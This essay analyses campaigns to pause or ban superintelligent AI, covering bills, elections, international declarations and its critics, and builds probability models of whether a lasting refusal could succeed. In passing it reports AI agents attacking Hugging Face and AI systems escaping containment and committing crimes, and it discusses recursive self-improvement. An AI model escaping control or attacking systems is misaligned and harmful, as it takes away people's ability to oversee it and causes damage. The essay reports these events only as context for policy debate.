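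The new threshold lies somewhere between AI and AI+, depending on whether "human" means an average person or the best one. On its own, it would permit a system that surpassed people only at designing AI, which Chalmers argues is enough to begin the process that leads to superintelligence. Casar seems to have seen this problem, since he said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. But if that halt is part of the temporary pause, the new department could later lift it.

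The ban is "permanent" only in that it has no end date, and any later Congress could repeal it. The immediate obstacle is passing it. The Los Angeles Times notes that Congress has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier in September, ten House members from both parties made a smaller request, urging their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

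### The midterm elections

In the November midterms, two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

Reports differ on how much AI committees spent on the midterms. The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) gives a figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own figures, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

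Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates and ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future did better largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Close races are a better test. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency industry money together and finds that the side the two industries backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

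The industry's best-known victory came in a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit.

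These results are stronger evidence of support for regulation than for refusal. Neither network campaigned for a ban, so candidates could take Public First's money and still support the development of superintelligence under federal supervision. Democrats also benefited from a national swing that had other causes. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but opposition to data centres is mostly about local effects.

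Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Casar called the result an early tremor of a much bigger "AI earthquake" in American politics. He wants the new Democratic majority in the House to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. His bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so he and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. To pass it, they would need 60 votes in the Senate, where a minority can block a bill, and the signature of a president who has promised never to stifle AI.

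### The United Nations, Paris and Bridgetown

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and by late November 32 countries and the European Commission had signed it. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

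In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. He welcomed the speeches but asked every country for licences, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". This is a much better target than the fixed capability limit the institute chose in 2023, which was set at GPT-4, because halting recursive self-improvement would block the process by which Chalmers expects AI+ to lead to AI++. The halt would be harder to enforce, because companies already use AI to help with research and there is no accepted distinction between helping with research and doing it autonomously.

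On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that, under its commitments, governments and developers would agree on a common way to assess risks, including loss of control, and would warn each other of serious incidents. Developers would also publish the known dangers of their systems, let independent experts test them, and establish ways to interrupt them. Being able to switch off a running model is useful, but it doesn't commit anyone to refrain from building a more powerful one.

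According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The US treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the US was not among the first governments to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI also signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

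Two weeks later, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards. According to dpa-AFX, he told reporters that his aim was "not to stop innovation".

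By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. Macron argued in a video message that developers should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market. Losing market access would be the agreement's first penalty, and a group of rich countries could apply it without American consent.

### If the campaigners got what they asked for

The table compares the main demands by the three requirements that a refusal must meet to defeat Chalmers's forecast.

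| Demand | Scope | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months |
| PauseAI | The most powerful general AI | Worldwide | Until safe and under democratic control |
| Stop AI | Artificial general intelligence | Governments that adopt the ban | Permanent |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Everyone | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
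| Stop the AI Race, March to July | Frontier models | Every major laboratory | Not specified |
| Stop the AI Race, November | Superintelligence | The United States and China | No end date |
| Sobel's bill | AI that can overpower the authorities | Britain, then a treaty | No end date |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Advanced AI | The United States | Until rules are in force |
| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that surpasses people in most domains | The United States, then treaties | Permanent |

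Pauses would restrict the widest range of systems, but for the shortest time. The pauses proposed by PauseAI, in the 2023 letter and in the American bill would stop work on systems well short of superintelligence, but all are temporary by design. The bans would last longer but start at a higher level of capability, so developers could keep improving their methods and buying chips while a ban was in force. As the earlier arithmetic on compute showed, this would make the last step to superintelligence steadily easier for anyone who decided to break the rules.

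A conditional delay would defeat the forecast only if nobody met the condition for centuries. In the earlier example, superintelligence still arrived more than two centuries before Chalmers's deadline, even after a sixty-year halt. Few campaigners would mind, because they want to prevent a catastrophe within their own lifetimes, and a sixty-year halt could achieve that.

Only Stop AI, the November marchers and the sponsors of the two bills have asked for a ban with no built-in end. Of these proposals, the bills come closest to meeting all three requirements, because both would commit a government to seeking a worldwide ban. But neither could bind China unless China agreed or other countries forced it to comply.

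### Critics of the campaigns

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others called the 2023 letter sensationalist. They thought it promoted a science-fiction scenario and distracted from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. One AI ethicist objected that nobody could enforce the pause. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismissed the letter as "virtue signalling".

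Gates's objection was sound in 2023, and the campaigners have largely adopted it. Stop the AI Race asked for a promise that took effect only if every major laboratory made it, and by November its supporters wanted a treaty. The objection about enforcement is also somewhat weaker now that bills provide for a regulator and prison terms, and MIRI has written inspection rules. The difficulties with hidden chips and better algorithms remain.

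The charge that the campaigns distract from present harms was stronger when the danger was hypothetical. Aguirre can now answer that AI systems have already escaped containment and committed crimes, so loss of control is one of those harms. The campaigns have also attracted people with more ordinary grievances. Marchers in San Francisco complained not only about extinction but also about rents, lost jobs and data centres' energy use. This makes the movement larger but its aims less clear.

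Other critics suspect that the warnings are hype, because a company that says its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Campaigners constantly repeat these warnings, and Miotti, Hunt and Persuasion all cite the heads of AI companies as witnesses. Their testimony is weaker than it looks because they have money at stake. The British MP Darren Jones responded to this problem in an open letter in September, arguing that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are sincere, since someone has to find out. His argument supports inspections and independent tests more than it supports a ban.

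The suspicion that regulation favours the largest companies applies to some demands more than others. Licences cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, so the Future of Life Institute's present programme could entrench the leaders. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have weakened OpenAI, which had the most advanced model, by giving everyone else time to catch up with GPT-4. A ban on superintelligence would take away the growth that the leaders' investors are paying for. Spending in the midterms suggests that the industry is divided, since Andreessen and Brockman paid to oppose stricter rules while Anthropic's supporters paid to promote them. Critics can fairly ask why Anthropic expects to do well under the rules it favours, but that question does not apply to PauseAI or Stop AI, which want Anthropic to stop.

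### Two readings of the record

A sceptic can describe these years as a failure. The signatories of 2023 asked for a six-month pause and did not get it, and more than three and a half years later companies are selling models far more capable than GPT-4. The protests remain tiny. The British government has rejected a ban, the American president has rejected international control, and the texts from Paris and Bridgetown limit nobody's research. Politicians have mostly taken up the weakest requests, for testing and incident reporting, and only a few have sponsored the strongest ones.

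Supporters can point to how quickly the debate has changed. In 2023, an open letter demanded a halt. By the end of 2026, legislators had put that demand into bills with criminal penalties, Vice President J. D. Vance had told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", and Altman and Amodei had accepted the case for slowing down. The Future of Life Institute titled its response to the midterms "The pro-human movement is winning".

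Both accounts are accurate, and the disagreement is partly about what the campaigners caused. Their influence is clearest in Britain, where ControlAI wrote the bill. Elsewhere, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have had more influence than any petition. Sanders referred to the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and Amodei gave it as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown. But ControlAI had spent a year and a half briefing lawmakers before the attack, and Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill within two months of the attack. This is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues mean by accident leveraging, although Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

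Company leaders have also moved towards delay. They now accept the main claim of the 2023 letter, that development can go too fast, but they still intend to reach superintelligence. Efforts to prevent superintelligence altogether have made less progress, producing two bills that neither government supports.

Three and a half years is a short time to judge a campaign for a treaty. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb, but a ban on superintelligence has to be in force before anyone builds one.

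## Estimates of how likely refusal is

The record of the campaigns gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about a refusal, but not a probability. Few people have published one, and neither Chalmers nor Hutter did. Philosophers have calculated the chance that humanity survives AI, and forecasters have predicted treaties and pauses in the next few years, but none of the published numbers is the chance that people refuse to build superintelligence for centuries.

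### A ban as one of four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving AI as layers of protection. They ask how likely each layer is to work if all the earlier ones have failed. AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails, so

P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Here t is the chance that the science proves too hard, b the chance of a ban if it doesn't, a the chance that powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity, and o the chance that people can detect and disable systems that do. Cappelen and his co-authors don't give their own value for b. They calculate the result for several imaginary people instead:

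| Imaginary person | Science too hard (t) | Ban, if it isn't (b) | Destruction | Ban is what stops AI, (1 − t) × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 9% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Believer in bans | 5% | 30% | 48% | 29% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 66% | 9% |

*Could Humanity Choose Not to Build Superintelligence?* rejects the strong optimist's figures as too confident but doesn't choose between the others, so none of these values of b is its forecast.

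Chalmers's defeaters correspond to b, because a defeater blocks a capacity that people have, and b assumes the science is feasible. The last column, which the philosophers don't calculate, measures something else. The strong optimist and the pessimist both get 9 percent there, because the optimist thinks a ban is nine times as likely as the pessimist does but expects that one will rarely be needed.

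The philosophers' ban has to last much longer than Chalmers's forecast requires. It also has to cover any AI that could threaten humanity's survival, which might include millions of systems no more intelligent than people. Someone who gives that ban a 20 percent chance should give a higher chance to a four-century refusal that covers only superintelligence.

The list of layers may be incomplete. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, mentions futures with many superhuman AI systems, which don't fit neatly into any of the four layers. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of destruction, but doubt that it is much too high. This doesn't affect b, because another way of surviving powerful AI wouldn't change whether people ban it.

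### Grossi's criticism

The philosopher Marco Grossi accepts the formula but thinks people will put the wrong numbers into it. Someone who knows nothing about the four layers might give each a 50 percent chance, which makes the chance of destruction 6.25 percent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this ignores how the layers depend on each other. The best way to monitor powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if those other systems are aligned. But oversight matters in the formula only after alignment has failed, and by then these methods have failed too. If they accounted for half the promise of oversight, its chance of success falls to 25 percent and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4 percent. (Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half.)

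He then adds a ban as a third method of oversight, since forbidding research is a crude way of stopping dangerous systems. If the ban has also failed, only one of the three methods remains. Oversight then has a one-in-six chance of working, and the chance of destruction is 10.4 percent.

These figures depend on how Grossi divides up oversight. He gives each method an equal share because he has no reason to favour any of them, and he admits that this principle is controversial. If he had listed ten methods, with one needing aligned AI, the chance of destruction would have risen only to 6.9 percent. He is still right that a guess about one layer should take account of what we learn from the failure of the earlier layers.

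The part of his paper most relevant to refusal is about failed bans. He imagines an accident that frightens governments into cutting AI research. A powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people are worse at controlling it because they have stopped studying AI. This makes a failed refusal more harmful, but it doesn't make refusal less likely to succeed. The harm would be smaller if safety research continued during the ban.

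Grossi also points out that assessing a risk can change it. Estimates of refusal can have the same effect, because in a stag hunt each party holds back only if it trusts the others to do so. Officials who read that a treaty has a 5 percent chance may decide not to negotiate, which helps keep the chance that low.

### Forecasts of treaties and pauses

Metaculus collects probability forecasts and scores their accuracy, while Manifold users bet play money. Both sites have hosted questions about international limits on AI. A Manifold market on a moratorium before 2034 has the most detailed terms. A moratorium counts only if governments announce an agreement or coordinated policy that halts the training or deployment of frontier AI beyond some threshold, with serious enforcement. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* requires the United States and China to sign an agreement that restricts frontier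 research because of the risk of extinction.

The other questions in the table are on Metaculus. The list shown with *US restricts compute before 2026?* includes one about an agreement between the two countries to limit frontier AI development and another about American limits on computing capacity. Metaculus also has questions about a treaty limiting AGI and a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members.

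| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement restricting research over extinction risk | Before 2027 | Manifold, March 2026 | 6% |
| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 9% |
| US–China treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 5% |
| International moratorium with enforcement | Before 2034 | Manifold, March 2026 | 23% |
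| US limits on computing capacity | Before 2050 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 40% |
| New international AI safety organisation | Before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 35% |

Forecasters think a new organisation is about four times as likely as an agreement to limit development by the same date. They are much less hopeful about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Professional forecasters and subject experts were already pessimistic about a treaty that included both countries when Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought them together to assess AI policies after the 2023 open letter.

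These estimates are rough. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that markets become more accurate as more people bet, but only about ten people had traded in each of the two Manifold markets. The Metaculus question on a US–China agreement had 144 forecasters, and the one on a treaty had 110.

Small differences in wording also change the estimates a great deal. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 40 percent chance that the United States and China would *sign* by 2035 a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, and a 25 percent chance that they would be *party* to one. Some gap makes sense, since a country can sign a treaty and never ratify it. But the first estimate had been 59 percent that January, when only 19 people had answered. A treaty that only monitored AI would count in both cases, so neither figure is the chance of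 a halt.

Forecasts about companies have a similar problem. A contract on the exchange Kalshi pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In early June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a 13 percent chance of this happening before 2027. OpenAI suspended part of its training that August. Taken literally, the contract's terms cover that suspension, but they would also cover a one-day pause on one small model. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* required a company to pause *all* its training runs above a certain size before 2026. Traders gave that a 4 percent chance in February 2025.

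One unlikely event shows how quickly such forecasts go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the 13 percent was wrong. The table's forecasts from June or earlier all predate the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown that followed.

In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* gave a 17 percent chance that the reason would be an effective international moratorium and a 33 percent chance that it would be a slump in AI. Both figures assume that humanity survives, so if the chance of survival were 70 percent, the overall chance that a moratorium saved humanity would be about 12 percent.

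Betting markets can't settle whether a refusal would last for centuries, because anyone who bets today would die before the bet paid out. The forecasts can help estimate whether governments will adopt a refusal, but not whether it would bind everyone or last.

### Adoption, reach and duration

An estimate of a lasting refusal can combine all three:

P(refusal) = A × R × (1 − h)^T

A is the chance that governments adopt a binding refusal before anyone builds superintelligence. R is the chance that the refusal, if adopted, reaches every capable actor. The last term is the chance that a refusal that reaches them all lasts T years, where h is the chance that it fails in any one year. If h is 1 percent, the refusal has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting 200. If h is 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting 200 years is 82 percent.

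Two sets of inputs, both purely illustrative, give very different answers for 200 years:

pessimistic: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.13 ≈ 1%

optimistic: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.82 ≈ 25%

The optimistic estimate is about 31 times the pessimistic one before rounding. Duration accounts for a factor of about six, adoption for 2.5 and reach for two. People who disagree about refusal may therefore disagree most about duration, which polls and forecasts hardly measure.

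Two centuries may also be too short. In the earlier calculation, a halt that began in 2100 had to last more than 290 years to defeat Chalmers's forecast. The table keeps the same values of A, R and h and changes only the length:

| Years the refusal must last | Pessimistic inputs | Optimistic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 60 | 3.3% | 28% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 27% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 22% |

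A pessimist should therefore think a ten-year halt is about 18 times as likely as one lasting three centuries. The length makes much less difference to an optimist's estimate.

The value of A depends on how much time governments have. If a treaty has a 5 percent chance between June 2026 and the end of 2029, that is about 1.5 percent a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of a treaty is 14 percent over ten years and 36 percent over 30. Someone who expects superintelligence within a decade should therefore use a smaller A than someone who expects it in 2060, even if they agree about politics. But a treaty that only limits AGI might fall well short of a refusal, so these figures are probably too high for A.

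Grossi's warning about dependence applies here too. R has to be the chance of full reach *given* adoption, which may be much higher than the chance averaged over all possible futures. Suppose the public and governments are equally likely to become alarmed about AI or to stay calm. If they are alarmed, the three factors are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which multiply to 38 percent. If they stay calm, the factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.2 percent. The chance of refusal is the average of the two products, 19 percent. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying would give only 8 percent, because it ignores that the alarm that produces a treaty also helps to extend and preserve it.

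The formula also omits some routes to refusal. Rival powers might deter each other without any agreement, or the few people able to build superintelligence might all decline. So even with the right inputs, the product is a lower bound on the chance of refusal, just as Cappelen and colleagues' product is an upper bound on the chance of destruction.

### Whether the yearly risk stays the same

A constant h is convenient but unlikely. The risk might fall as the norm against building superintelligence grows stronger. Officials build careers on enforcing the norm, companies stop planning around superintelligence, and people grow up thinking that building it is unacceptable. If h starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years, the chance that a refusal lasts 200 years is about 51 percent, compared with 13 percent if h stays constant.

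The risk might also rise as better chips and methods make superintelligence easier to build and more actors become able to build it. If h starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 50 years, it reaches only 1.6 percent after two centuries, but the chance that refusal lasts that long is 34 percent, compared with 82 percent if h stays at 0.1 percent.

Both changes could happen at once. A new ban would probably be most fragile in its first decades, when the industry it closed still had money, staff and political allies. The risk of collapse might then decline for a generation or two before cheaper computing pushed it up again. That later rise would depend largely on whether the ban also slowed research into chips and training methods.

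Cappelen and colleagues worry about growing dependence on AI. The longer governments wait, the more this dependence lowers A. It could also raise h after a ban that left existing systems in use, if people kept finding reasons to want slightly better ones.

The relevant h is the yearly chance of a lapse long enough for someone to build superintelligence. This is lower than the chance that a treaty collapses, because the refusal survives if a government abandons a ban and its successor restores it five years later, before anyone has finished building.

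The history of human cloning is weak evidence for choosing between the two values of h. If the yearly risk of a human clone had been 1 percent, the chance of none in the past 29 years would have been 75 percent. If the risk had been 0.1 percent, that chance would have been 97 percent, only 1.3 times as high.

If the two yearly risks are equally likely, the chance that a refusal lasts 200 years is the average of 13 and 82 percent, about 48 percent. Averaging the risks first, to 0.55 percent a year, gives 33 percent, which is too low. Most of the 48 percent comes from the low-risk case, in which a refusal usually survives. A refusal that had already lasted a century would therefore be more likely to be a low-risk one, and would justify more confidence than a new one, even if its actual yearly risk had never changed.

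### How evidence should change an estimate

Polls and campaigns are evidence of a coming refusal only so far as they are likelier in a world heading for refusal than in one that isn't. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(evidence, if refusal is coming) / P(evidence, if it isn't)

Multiplying the odds of refusal by this ratio gives the new odds. An initial estimate of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. Even dramatic evidence leaves the estimate unchanged if its ratio is 1.

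The table applies this rule to five kinds of evidence. The percentages are guesses, chosen to illustrate the method.

| Evidence | Chance if a lasting refusal is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans oppose superintelligence | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 6% |
| A leading developer pauses training for weeks | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7% |
| A leading developer stops for two years while rivals overtake it | 20% | 4% | 5 | 21% |
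| US law bans superintelligence, with criminal penalties | 50% | 10% | 5 | 21% |
| The United States and China verify a joint halt | 40% | 4% | 10 | 34% |

Public unease is weak evidence that humanity will refuse to build superintelligence, because it is common whether or not refusal follows. People can worry about a technology that their government still permits, as Americans have about AI since at least 2023.

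Further polls with the same result add almost nothing, since they measure the same opinion again. Treating ten such polls as independent would multiply the odds by 1.3 ten times and raise the estimate from 5 to about 39 percent. A poll would be more informative if it found a result that is rare in a world that keeps building, such as a majority still in favour of a ban after hearing that the ban could delay a cure for cancer.

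Signatures are weak evidence that humanity will refuse, because most people give up nothing by signing and, as Musk showed in 2023, signers can still go on to build. A bill's introduction is also weak evidence because it takes only a few sponsors, whereas its passage is stronger evidence because a majority must accept the drawbacks. A campaign that is weak evidence can still make refusal more likely. ControlAI's briefings would do so if they changed how legislators vote, and the effect would be visible in the votes.

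An action is strong evidence of refusal when it would seriously set back a developer that intended to build superintelligence anyway. A developer that plans to finish next year can pause for six weeks without losing much, particularly if it needs the time to fix a safety problem. It is much less likely to give up its lead for two years. The length of a pause and how far it sets the developer back therefore matter more than the company's stated reasons.

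A verified agreement has the highest ratio for the same reason. Scher and colleagues propose letting foreign inspectors count a country's chips and examine its data centres, which a government planning a secret project would hesitate to allow. The ratio would be much lower without inspections, because a government can sign an agreement it intends to break, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

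The absence of such evidence should also change the estimate, though by less. If the table's figures apply to a ten-year period, and that period passes without a verified halt, the ratio is 60/96, or about 0.6, and a 5 percent estimate falls to about 3 percent.

Much doubt would remain even if governments adopted a binding refusal, because adoption is only the first of the three factors. Adoption would raise the estimate from about 1 percent to 4 percent with the pessimistic inputs and a 200-year requirement, and from 25 to 49 percent with the optimistic inputs.
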